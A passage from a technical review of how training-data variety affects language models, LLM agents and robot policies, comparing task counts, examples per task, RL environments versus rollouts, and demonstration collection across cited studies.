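Scores on the eight trained tasks peaked when models were tuned on about 200 tasks, then fell as more were added. Larger models peaked later and lost less, which would be expected if tasks interfere more in small models. Scores on MMLU, which was not in the training set, kept rising log-linearly with the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before 1,836. In the 2021 FLAN experiment, by contrast, tuning had made the smaller models worse at unseen tasks. A developer who chose the number of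 tasks from trained-task scores alone would stop at about 200 and miss much of the benefit for unseen tasks.

### Why the count of tasks can mislead

About 1,550 of the 1,836 tasks in the Flan Collection came from Super-NaturalInstructions. When Longpre and colleagues weighted all sources equally and left out Super-NaturalInstructions, the MMLU score fell by only 0.5 points, from 47.3 to 46.8. Leaving out P3, which contributed far fewer tasks, lowered the score by 2.6 points.

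A comparison of whole collections shows the same thing. The 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 35.6 on MMLU after training on Super-NaturalInstructions and 41.4 after training on the original FLAN collection, which has only 62 tasks. Both tests gave the model an instruction but no worked examples. The comparison shows that a task from one collection can help as much as many from another, but it does not show that fewer tasks are better, because the collections also differ in wording, format and amount of data.

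Longpre and colleagues created some of their most useful tasks without new labels by reversing existing tasks, so that a dataset of questions and answers also trained the model to write a question for a given answer. Without these reversed tasks, the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while the score on trained tasks stayed at 73.8. Reversing existing tasks is therefore worth trying before paying for more labelled data.

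Adding a few well-chosen tasks can also give a model a new kind of ability. Iyer and colleagues took 14 datasets whose answers include a written chain of reasoning, withheld two, and added the other 12 as between 1% and 4% of the training mixture. ROUGE-L on the two withheld datasets rose from 12.2 to 31.6. A 1% share produced the largest overall gain.

### What the gains measure

Part of the gain may come from familiarity with a collection's format. T0, an 11-billion-parameter T5 that another group had tuned on different prompts, scored 32.3 on Super-NaturalInstructions, about two points above the untuned model. Wang and colleagues suspected that the prompts were too different in style. If so, a model tuned on more tasks from one collection is partly learning how that collection phrases instructions and answers, which may not help with a user's request.

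The metric is a smaller worry. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.998 between ROUGE-L and human ratings of several models. ROUGE-L fails on individual tasks such as correcting grammar, where a model can score well by copying the input. But Longpre and colleagues found the same log-linear trend on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored only on correct answers.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families. They compared each tuned model with its base model, which got worked examples in the prompt instead of instruction tuning. The tuned and base models did well on many of the same tasks, and the overlap also depended on the kinds of task in the tuning data. They concluded that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do, and that tuning mainly makes existing abilities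 easier to use.

The correlation alone does not prove this, because an easy task raises both scores. But this explanation is consistent with how few examples instruction tuning needs. If a model can already translate or summarise, 64 examples may be enough to show it when to do so. "Unseen" in all these experiments means absent from instruction tuning. The pretraining text may have included very similar tasks, in which case the results overstate how well tuning on some tasks prepares a model for entirely new ones.

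### From task collections to written reasoning

Developers no longer have to gather tasks by hand. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a way to turn ordinary web documents into instructions with answers. The method used 4.3 million distinct instruction templates to write about 1.08 billion instructions. The number of distinct templates grew slowly, in proportion to the number of documents raised to the power of 0.24, so ten times as many documents gave only about 1.7 times as many templates.

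Models that reason at length are now usually trained on problems with worked solutions from a stronger model, often thousands of tokens long. These datasets contain many problems but few kinds of task, mostly mathematics, programming and science. Under the definition used here, a new algebra problem counts as another example of a trained task.

None of the recent experiments with fixed totals varies the number of distinct tasks and then tests a current model on withheld kinds of task. The finding that more tasks help with unseen tasks still stands, but the evidence for it comes from older models. The new experiments do change the advice about examples within a task.

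In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of mathematics problems while keeping the total number of solutions roughly the same. A stronger model wrote the solutions, in settings ranging from 128 for each of 500 problems to 4 for each of 16,000. They then trained four models from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on the correct solutions only. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was almost the same in every setting.

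They also trained models only on solutions with wrong final answers, and these models reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct solutions. Based on the two results, they suggested that the models already know the mathematics and mainly learn how to reason step by step. To test this, they trained models only on problems the models could already solve, and scores on separate benchmarks still improved. If training mainly teaches step-by-step reasoning, 500 problems can teach it as well as 16,000. The result would probably be different for a task that requires facts the model lacks.

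Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found that variety can hurt if it lowers quality. They compared questions from many sources, holding each training set at 31,600 examples. Questions from the best one or two sources trained better models than a mixture of the best 8 or 16. On programming benchmarks, training on questions from the best source led to a score of 27.5, compared with 7.0 for another source. Each source added to the mixture was worse than the ones before it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety.

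They also found, in agreement with Yu and colleagues, that a developer short of good questions can benefit from collecting more solutions to each one, up to at least 16. This is much cheaper than finding 16 times as many questions.

Variety did help in other studies. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varied prompts combined with written reasoning are enough for fine-tuned models to solve harder tasks than they trained on. For agents, *DIVE* (2026) reports that increasing the variety of tools helps when the number of demonstrations is held fixed.

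### Small curated sets

Several groups have argued that a small set of excellent examples is better than a large one. In *LIMA* (2023), training on 2,000 varied questions from the Stack Exchange forums produced a better model than training on 2,000 less varied ones from the how-to site wikiHow. The paper also found that adding more examples without more variety might not help. The first result is closer to the old pattern than the slogan "less is more" suggests, because the two sets were the same size and differed in variety.

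LIMO applied the idea to mathematics. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), LIMO's developers collected solutions to 2,125 problems from three reasoning models, kept the best solution to each, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the top 800. Using so few examples reduces the compute needed for training more than it reduces the work of preparing data, since the developers still had to generate and rank the solutions they discarded.

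*LIMI* (2025) reports an even larger difference for agents. A model trained on 78 curated examples scored 73.5% on a benchmark of agent tasks, while a model trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8%. The datasets differ in content and quality as well as size, so the result shows that bad data can waste a training budget, but not that 10,000 examples as good as the 78 would have produced a worse model.

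When data quality is kept similar, training on more examples tends to give better results. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sets of 1,000 to 500,000 questions from one broad collection, and the models kept improving as the sets grew. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model did better when trained on their larger sets than on LIMO or S1K, a similar curated set. Guha and colleagues also beat LIMO by training a seven-billion-parameter model on their final set of 1.2 million examples.

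Model size may explain some of the disagreement. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best with larger models. LIMO's model had four times as many parameters as the models that did better with large sets, and it may already have had most of the ability it needed. The advantage of careful selection also seems to fade as datasets grow. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) cites evidence that selection methods can do worse than random choice when the pool or the selected set is large.

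### Repeating examples or collecting new ones

A developer can also use training compute to repeat the same examples. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct examples. The examples were long written solutions in mathematics, programming and other areas. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model averaged 39% on mathematics and science benchmarks after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, but 17% after one pass over 51,200.

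Much of the difference came from the model learning to finish its answers. It finished only 24% of them within the length limit after a single pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Repetition helped only up to a point. Qwen3-4B did best with 8 passes over 6,400 examples, scoring 29%, and fell to 12% with 128 passes over 400.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give nearly the opposite advice. They tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four companies' real tasks, such as customer support. Beyond about two passes through the training data, the error on new examples rose, the quality of answers did not improve, and the models got worse at following other instructions. Fresh examples and larger models both reduced the error every time. How much fresh examples helped depended mostly on the dataset and little on the model's size.

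The results probably differ because the models had to learn different things. Kopiczko and colleagues taught base models to reason at length and then tested them on competition problems, while O'Neill and colleagues tested models on the same tasks they were trained on. A model may need to see examples repeatedly to learn a general habit, but may need more different examples to learn a particular company's task.

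Trained tasks also keep benefiting from examples long after unseen tasks stop. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model tuned separately on 30 tasks. Some tasks improved with as few as 50 examples, but performance tended to level off later, before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The Super-NaturalInstructions figure of 64 examples is therefore a poor guide for a developer whose users mostly need the trained tasks.

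### Choosing which tasks get the examples

Even when the number of tasks and the total number of examples are fixed, a developer has to decide how many examples each task gets. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) sets these shares by measuring how the tasks relate to one another, and tests this method with totals of 25,000 to 100,000 examples. On Llama-2-7B, the resulting mixture beat an equal split by up to 7 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks. With random selection, some scores rose and others fell as the total grew.

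This is the nearest recent equivalent to the old experiments, although Llama-2 dates from 2023. It suggests that a larger budget can be wasted if the new examples go to tasks barely related to the ones users need.

Guessing which tasks those are can go wrong. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, tuned the mixture for a later training stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It started from a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts, which was already hard to beat, and then tried giving each subject more weight while keeping the total number of prompts fixed. Giving programming more weight made the model worse at programming.

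## Reinforcement learning for language-model agents: environments, tasks and rollouts

Instruction tuning needs a correct output for every example, whereas reinforcement learning only needs a way to score the model's own attempts. If a program can generate problems and check the answers, examples are unlimited, and the developer has to decide how varied the problems should be. For an agent, that means choosing between new environments, new tasks in existing environments, and more rollouts of the same tasks.

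### What an extra rollout adds

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The main experiments in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO collects several attempts, called rollouts, at the same problem and compares each one's score with the group's average. If all the rollouts succeed or all fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

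If a model solves a problem half the time, eight rollouts have a 99% chance of including both a success and a failure, so further rollouts mostly make the comparison more precise. If the model solves the problem only 1% of the time, eight rollouts have a 7.7% chance of including both, and 32 have a 27.5% chance. Extra rollouts therefore help most with problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

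In experiments by He and colleagues, extra rollouts per problem soon made little difference. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to solve maths problems using Python. Going from 2 rollouts per problem to 8 raised success on new problems from 25.4% to 30.6%, but going from 8 to 32 raised it only to 31.2%.

More rollouts per problem also leave less compute for other things, because

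total rollouts = problems per update × rollouts per problem × number of updates.

Their standard setting uses 256 problems per update, 8 rollouts per problem and 1,000 updates, for a total of about 2 million rollouts. With that total fixed, using 16 rollouts per problem would mean halving either the problems per update or the number of updates.

### Unlimited examples of one task

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 generators of reasoning problems by hand. Each has a template for the question, a program that fills it in, and a program that checks the answer. The sorting generator produces random lists and makes them longer to raise the difficulty. Some generators produce problems that are much easier to check than to solve. For example, to make a Sudoku puzzle, the program blanks out some cells in a completed grid, and the checker only applies the rules.

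An unlimited supply of problems stops helping if they are too easy or too hard. Zeng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model in separate runs on sorting and multiplication. When the generator produced only easy problems, the model eventually solved them all and stopped learning. When difficulty varied widely, a large share of the problems were too easy or too hard to teach the model anything. Training worked best when it started with the easiest problems and raised the difficulty each time the model solved 90% of the hardest ones so far.

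They call each generator an environment, but under the definitions used here each generator is a task, and a new list to sort is another example. In He and colleagues' maths experiments, an environment is a version of the Python tool and every maths problem is a task, so their "tasks" are closer to what this reference calls examples. A finding that "environments matter more than tasks" can therefore mean different things in the two studies.

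### Exponents for environments, tasks and rollouts

In the maths setting, He and colleagues count two versions of the Python tool as different environments if they differ in the available commands, what the tool stores, how it responds, or how it checks results. One version keeps variables between calls, while another discards them. Other versions block a common library or cut off the output after 200 characters. Their generator produced 2,048 versions, of which only 256 were distinct under this rule.

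From a baseline of 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 rollouts per task–environment pair, they varied one quantity at a time and held the other two fixed. They varied model size in a separate sweep. The last column of the table shows how much each quantity would have to grow to halve the part of the loss that depends on it.

| Quantity | Range | Exponent | Increase needed to halve its part of the loss |
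|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 8 to 256 | 0.41 | 5 times |
| Model size | 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Tasks | 320 to 10,240 | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Rollouts per pair | 1 to 32 | 0.11 | 545 times |

Rollouts had the smallest exponent, even though the total amount of data grew 32-fold in the sweep over rollouts, which should have favoured them. When He and colleagues held the number of tokens equal, the exponent for rollouts fell to 0.08.

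Each run in the sweeps over environments and tasks used about 2 million rollouts. The paper describes 256,000 task–environment pairs per run, each used once, but 8 environments and 10,240 tasks can form only 81,920 pairs. The runs with the fewest environments or tasks must have repeated some pairs, so the number of rollouts per pair cannot have been the same in every run.

The ranking of environments, tasks and rollouts was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and domain. The domains included software engineering, web browsing, simulated apps and online search, and the models included one from Meta's Llama family. Scoring intermediate steps as well as the final result made each rollout as useful as about 1.4 to 2.1 rollouts scored only on the final result, but did not change the exponents for environments or tasks.

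Larger models may gain slightly more from variety. On maths, the environment exponent was 0.38 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.41 for the 8-billion model and 0.43 for the 14-billion model. The task exponent rose from 0.23 to 0.27 over the same range. This agrees with the results from video games and AdA, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The data sweeps stopped at 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the trend continues beyond that size.

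The maths tests used competition problems, which were new examples of a trained kind of task. The exponent of 0.41 therefore shows that practice with varied versions of a tool helped the model solve new maths problems, but not that the model could handle a new kind of task. In software engineering and simulated apps, where the tests used unseen worlds, the environment exponents were 0.39 and 0.45, again the largest of the three in each domain.

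### A mismatch in the measurements

Other results in the same paper suggest that these exponents are much too large. To choose which values to hold fixed, He and colleagues first ran a calibration with the same model on the same maths problems. Quadrupling each quantity had these effects on success:

| Quantity | Increase | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 64 to 256 | 28.1% | 31.2% |
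| Tasks | About 2,600 to 10,200 | 27.9% | 30.9% |
| Rollouts per pair | 2 to 8 | 25.4% | 30.6% |

In the main sweep, loss (minus the logarithm of the success rate) reportedly fell with a slope of about 0.37 between 64 and 256 environments. At that slope, if success was 31.2% with 256 environments, it would be about 14% with 64. In the calibration, success with 64 environments was 28.1%, which implies a slope of only about 0.06.

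Another of their tests fits the calibration better. A model trained in 16 environments, chosen to cover every available feature of the tool, solved 27.8% of problems, compared with 34.5% for one trained in 256. This improvement over a sixteenfold increase in environments implies a slope of about 0.07, although the 16 environments were more varied than a random selection would be.

The calibration also casts some doubt on the ranking, because quadrupling rollouts helped more than quadrupling environments. But the ranges tested differ, and rollouts helped little beyond 8, so the calibration does not show that adding rollouts is generally the better use of a budget. He and colleagues claim only that the ranking is reliable, and present the exponents as estimates for the models and tests they used. A developer would need to check the 0.41 exponent in a pilot before using it to predict the benefit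 of doubling the number of environments.

### More tasks in too few environments

The benefit of extra tasks also depends on how many environments they run in. He and colleagues varied both numbers together and found that with few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. A likely reason is that the agent learns habits that work only in those environments, and extra tasks there do not reveal the problem. For example, if every training environment prints results in the same format, an agent can do well on thousands of tasks without learning to read any other format.

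To describe this dependence, they added a correction to the usual sum of power laws:

−0.18 × (environments × tasks)^(−0.21).

The correction lowers the predicted loss, most strongly when there are few tasks and few environments. It shrinks as tasks are added, which cancels part of the benefit of adding them. With the paper's other fitted constants, this shrinkage cancels about a quarter of the benefit of going from 320 to 10,240 tasks with 8 environments, and about an eighth with 256.

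The formula therefore describes a much weaker dependence than "almost no improvement" suggests. In a separate check, repeating the sweeps with the other quantities held at a quarter of their usual values, including 64 environments instead of 256, lowered the task exponent only from 0.26 to 0.22. If extra tasks do become nearly useless, this probably happens with far fewer than 64 environments.

Tasks and environments also can't be budgeted for entirely separately. He et al. wrote tasks as general goals and matched them to compatible environments. On average, a maths problem could run in 41 environments and a web task in 9. A new environment can therefore give existing tasks a new setting, but a new task doesn't add new tools or rules.

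### New worlds and variants of the same world

A new environment can be a new world, such as another code repository or app, or a variant of an existing one with different tools or rules. Most environments in this study were variants. The 128 software environments, for example, came from only 11 repositories.

To compare the two, He and colleagues held the number of environments at 64 and varied the number of worlds the environments came from. They kept the numbers of rollouts, distinct tasks and training updates the same. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that the agents completed.

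| Worlds × variants of each | Software repositories | Simulated apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 24.0 |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 28.5 |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 31.3 |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1 | 36.5 | Not tested |

More worlds gave better results at every step. This is stronger evidence than the exponents because the budgets were matched and the result does not depend on a fitted curve.

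The gains shrank quickly, however. In software, going from one repository to two raised success by 4.4 percentage points, while going from four to eight raised it by 0.9. Each step also halved the number of variants per world, so the best split of 64 environments may not be far beyond eight worlds with eight variants each. They estimated that, at four worlds with 16 variants each, doubling the number of worlds helped as much as tripling the number of variants.

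The fitted exponent was 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for variants. The variant exponent is close to the task exponent of 0.24 to 0.27 in the same domains, so the advantage of environments over tasks came mostly from new worlds. But the fit uses eleven combinations, none with more than eight worlds. A separate sweep over 1 to 11 software repositories gave a similar exponent of 0.46. Neither experiment shows what would happen with hundreds of worlds.

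Maths is an exception because it has only one world, the Python tool, so its exponent of 0.41 is for variants. This is higher than the 0.28 measured elsewhere. He and colleagues suggest that variants matter more when there are no other worlds to provide variety.

Developers can also run out of useful variants. The generators in this study could combine their features in only 384 distinct ways, so further variety would require designing new features. Changing only the random seeds, which produced new content under the same tool rules, added little. The exponent was 0.07, lower than for extra rollouts.

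In an experiment called PhantomEnvironments, training in one fictional world carried over to unseen worlds of the same kind, which suggests that training in many worlds is not always necessary. This need not contradict the results above. If the new worlds share the trained world's rules and differ mainly in their contents, an agent that has learned the rules can reuse them. Developers should therefore check whether users' environments will have new rules or only new contents before spending budget on more worlds.

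### Rules for counting tasks

The task exponent could depend on how researchers decide that two tasks are distinct. He and colleagues started with 10,240 maths tasks and tried six rules for removing duplicates. These are four of them:

| Rule for a distinct task | Tasks remaining | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Count every task | 10,240 | 0.238 |
| Descriptions differ enough in meaning | 8,460 | 0.261 |
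| Solutions use different patterns of tool calls | 6,120 | 0.243 |
| Checking programs have different structures | 6,980 | 0.251 |

The other two rules gave exponents in the same range, so the ranking of environments above tasks did not depend on the rule.

The stability of the exponent is less informative than it looks. A rule that removes the same share of tasks at every training-set size changes the constant in the power law but not the exponent, so two rules could give different counts of distinct tasks and the same exponent. The choice of rule matters more for cost. If differences in tool calls are the right measure, a developer has to buy about 1.7 of these maths problems to get one distinct problem.

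He and colleagues also asked three volunteers to judge whether 500 pairs of tasks required materially different skills or uses of tools. The rule based on tool calls matched the majority judgement for 87% of pairs, the rule based on descriptions for 80%, and counting every task as distinct for 68%. Comparing solutions is therefore better when they are available, since tasks with very different wording can require nearly the same steps.

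### More kinds of reasoning problem

Zeng and colleagues tested whether training on more kinds of reasoning problem helps with unseen kinds. They set aside 50 of their 400 problem generators for testing and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. The training procedure was the same each time, so a model trained on more generators saw fewer problems from each. Under this report's definitions, the experiment varies the number of tasks.

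They repeated the experiment with four models, one with 7 billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion. All four did better on the 50 withheld generators when trained on more generators. More data from one generator could not replace the additional generators, since even a single generator could produce as many multiplication problems as training required.

The result is good evidence that variety helps with unseen tasks, but not a precise measure of how much. The four sets were nested, and the kinds of problem in them changed along with the number. The set of four contained multiplication, division, sorting and a game based on Euclid's algorithm. The set of 16 added logic and graph problems, which are closer to many of the test problems. A different first set of four might have done much better.

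The test may also have favoured broad training because it used only the five lowest difficulty levels. A model that trains on one generator can learn to solve hard versions of that problem, but this skill adds little to its score on the test. In another experiment, training on 256 generators with a fixed, wide range of difficulty led to worse results than training on the same 256 with adaptive difficulty. Having many tasks can therefore help less if their difficulty does not suit the model.

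In *SCALER*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) automatically converted programming-contest problems into 2,739 generators, then trained models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 8, 64, 512 or all of them. The training budget stayed fixed, and each larger set contained the smaller ones. Both models improved as the number of generators grew.

Their tests were five public benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and general reasoning, instead of withheld generators. These benchmarks use different formats from the training problems, so they measure whether the training helps with other kinds of problems. But the models had probably seen similar questions in pretraining, so the results are weaker evidence about unseen tasks than results on the 50 withheld generators.

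With a fixed budget, more generators also mean less time to reach hard problems in each one. *SCALER* handles this trade-off by training on 64 generators at a time. It replaces a generator when its difficulty has stopped rising, the model keeps failing, or the model has spent several updates at the maximum difficulty. A replaced generator can return after the model has improved. Removing this procedure, or choosing difficulty at random, made the 4-billion-parameter model worse. A developer with thousands of tasks can therefore improve results by choosing which ones to train on at each stage, without buying more.

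### More environments for tool use

Studies of tool use count environments in the sense used here, since each environment has its own tools and stored data. Their evidence that adding environments helps is weaker, because they often change the amount or quality of data at the same time.

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 85 environments with 842 tools for areas such as travel, finance and office work. They trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 or 85 environments, first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. They tested the models on BFCL-v3, a separate benchmark in which models have to call the right functions over several turns of conversation. At all three sizes, models trained on more environments scored higher.

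They describe the returns as diminishing because going from 75 environments to 85 helped less than going from 50 to 75, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. Even if every doubling brought the same improvement, the second step would bring less than a third of the gain of the first. Three environment counts this close together cannot show when adding more stops helping.

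The experiment also does not clearly separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more examples. The training procedure was the same each time, but a smaller set of environments probably also came with fewer conversations, because each conversation uses particular environments. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more data.

The *DIVE* result avoids this problem because the number of demonstrations stayed fixed, but it concerns tool variety rather than the number of environments.

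*Agent-World* (2026) used many more environments. Its developers started from descriptions of real tool services and product plans, collected matching data from the web, and generated tools to read and change that data. They built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. As the number of environments grew, the average score on parts of three public tool-use benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%.

The improvement is large, but it is evidence for environments specifically only if every point used the same amount of training. The full training recipe included 40,000 demonstrations from a stronger model and 5,000 reinforcement-learning tasks, or about 2.5 of these tasks per environment. The benchmarks were separate from the training data, but some of their tools may resemble the training tools because both draw on real services.

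*Agent-World* also used the environments to decide which tasks to add. After a round of training, it tested the agent on newly generated tasks, and another model looked for patterns in the agent's failures. *Agent-World* then generated more tasks in the environments where the agent was weak. This makes more use of existing environments, but later rounds then differ from earlier ones in the choice of tasks as well as the amount of training.

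### Environment counts and small differences

Comparisons between whole training sets show that more environments do not guarantee a better agent. *EnvFactory* compared its models with two others that started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average over several tool-use benchmarks.

| Training set | Environments | Training tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 29.23 |
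| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 28.65 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.72 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.40 |

The model trained in 526 environments did slightly worse than the starting model, while the one trained in 85 did best. These sets also differ in how realistic the tools are, how the requests sound and how training proceeds. The table therefore shows that such differences can outweigh a sixfold difference in the number of environments, not that fewer environments are better.

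The 0.68-point difference between EnvFactory and EnvScaler is too small for a developer to conclude much from it. EnvScaler scored higher on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3, with 51.88 against 49.00, so which training set looks best depends on the benchmark.

*SCALER* illustrates how much a minor setting can change the results. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its training set beat the hand-built generators of Zeng and colleagues by 54.25 to 53.52 on average. In a test with the smaller model, its developers doubled the number of updates they waited before replacing a generator that was always too hard or had reached its maximum difficulty. This lowered the average from 40.18 to 38.12, a drop nearly three times as large as the gap between the two training sets.

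## Robot learning: scenes, objects, tasks and demonstrations

A program can generate thousands of software environments for an agent, but a person usually has to show a robot what to do. Most robots run a policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Most policies learn by imitating demonstrations, usually collected by teleoperation, in which an operator steers the robot through the task. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports that each demonstration takes about 48 seconds of operator time, including putting the objects back, so 150 demonstrations take about two hours.

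Varied demonstrations take longer to collect. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) points out that each change of table height, camera position or starting arrangement means setting up a new scenario. Suppose that moving to a new room takes half an hour. Recording 1,600 demonstrations then takes about 22 hours in one room, about 37 hours across 32 rooms, and more than 800 hours if each is recorded in a different room. Collection time can therefore differ almost fortyfold between datasets of the same size.

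*Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that simulation and recordings of people each produce demonstrations about five times as fast as teleoperation. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no general figure for how much of this data it takes to replace a given amount of a robot's own physical experience.

### Fifty demonstrations in each of 32 places

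In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how much a policy gains from new places, new objects and extra demonstrations. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a portable, hand-held gripper. Most were of two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its mat.

For the main experiment, the researchers collected up to 120 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places, using a different bottle or mouse in every place. They trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these place–object pairs, and on varying shares of the demonstrations from each pair. They tested every policy in eight new places with two new objects in each. Testers gave points for each step of the task, and the researchers converted these points to a score between 0 and 1.

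The gap between the score and a perfect 1 shrank roughly as a power law in the number of pairs. By extrapolation, a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs. A policy trained on 32 pairs scored about 0.93, so the exponent must be around 0.5.

Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. This resembles the finding of Cioba and colleagues that the best number of examples per task stays constant as the budget grows. If that is true here, any increase in the budget should go to new pairs. But 50 is the point where more demonstrations of the same pairs stop helping, and the best split of a fixed total could have fewer per pair. For example, 64 pairs with 25 demonstrations each might do better than 32 pairs with 50.

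Increasing the number of pairs also increased the amount of data, which biased the comparison in favour of variety. However, when Lin and colleagues varied only the number of places and kept the total number of demonstrations constant, more places still gave better results.

They also tested using several objects in each place. With few places, extra objects improved the policy, but with 16 places, four objects per place were barely better than one. With 16 places and 64 objects, performance levelled off at 800 demonstrations, which is again 50 per place but only about 12 per object.

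They therefore recommend using as many places as possible with one object in each, and suggest that about 32 place-object pairs with 50 demonstrations each are generally enough. They tested this advice on folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new places with new objects.

None of these tests involved a new task. Under the definition used here, pouring from an unfamiliar bottle in an unfamiliar kitchen is a new example of a trained task. Lin and colleagues left out new tasks because they expected studying them to require data from thousands of tasks. They also warned that more dexterous tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per pair. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that most research on scaling robot data has aimed at breadth, so the figure of 50 may be a poor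 guide for precise work.

### Varied scenes, tasks and demonstrators

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, compared different kinds of variety at a fixed amount of data. They used AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million demonstrations, all from one model of robot. They pretrained three copies of the same policy, each on a different tenth of the collection, then trained each copy further on the same demonstrations of four test tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich.

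| Pretraining data | Average score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| A random 10% of scenes | 0.33 |
| The 10% of tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| A random 10% of the demonstrations of every task | 0.46 |
| The whole collection | 0.58 |

Among datasets of the same size, the most varied one gave the best result. Going from few scenes to full variety raised the score by 0.13, and then using ten times as much data raised it by about the same amount again. The dataset of relevant tasks gave a lower score, even though 71% of its demonstrations involved the skills in the test, compared with 59% in the most varied dataset.

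Scene variety mattered more than task variety when the test changed the surroundings or the objects: the most varied dataset beat the one with few scenes by 0.13, and the one with few tasks by 0.08 or 0.09. This comparison slightly understates the value of task variety, because Shi and colleagues hand-picked the 10% of tasks in the few-task dataset for their relevance, and a random 10% might have done worse.

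Differences between demonstrators could make the policy worse. A policy of this kind predicts a short, fixed-length sequence of movements from each camera image. If one operator pours quickly and another slowly, nearly identical images are paired with different sequences. Shi and colleagues trained a second network to predict the typical speed for each situation and used it to rescale the demonstrations. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as from 2.5 times as much pretraining data. They kept differences in path, such as approaching an object from the left or the right, because both are valid ways to do the task. The experiment removed differences in speed but did not vary the number of operators, so it does not show that one operator is better than several.

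### Fewer episodes or fewer tasks

A robot that does well on the tasks it was trained on can still do badly on new ones. Xiaomi Robotics (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, tested its model on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. The model completed 57.1% of the multi-step tasks it was trained on but 32.1% of new ones. Another model in the comparison fell from 48.3% to 7.9%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the number of tasks with the number of examples per task most directly, in *RynnValue*. They trained a value model, which estimates from observations of a robot how many seconds remain until it completes the instruction. Developers can use these estimates as rewards in reinforcement learning.

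One series of training datasets kept every task but only 1% to 75% of its episodes (recorded attempts). The other kept 1% to 75% of the tasks, with all their episodes. At each percentage, the two datasets contained a similar number of episodes, and both series ended with the full dataset. The test measured the error in the predicted time on tasks absent from training.

When every task was included, the error stopped falling after a small fraction of the episodes. When the number of tasks varied, the error kept falling up to the full dataset. Since both series end with the full dataset, a small share of the episodes from every task must do nearly as well as the full dataset, and much better than all the episodes from a small share of the tasks.

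This is strong evidence that training on more tasks helps with unseen tasks, because the totals were similar and the test tasks were new. But the value model only estimates progress and doesn't control a robot. It can detect that a drawer is nearly closed without learning how hard to push it. A policy may therefore need more demonstrations of each task than a value model does.

### Practice in simulation with new scenes and objects

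Reinforcement learning replaces demonstrations with the robot's own attempts, which need no operator in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started with π0.5, an existing general-purpose policy that picked up household objects in about 30% of simulated attempts. They counted each combination of object and scene as a task and gave the policy 200 attempts at each.

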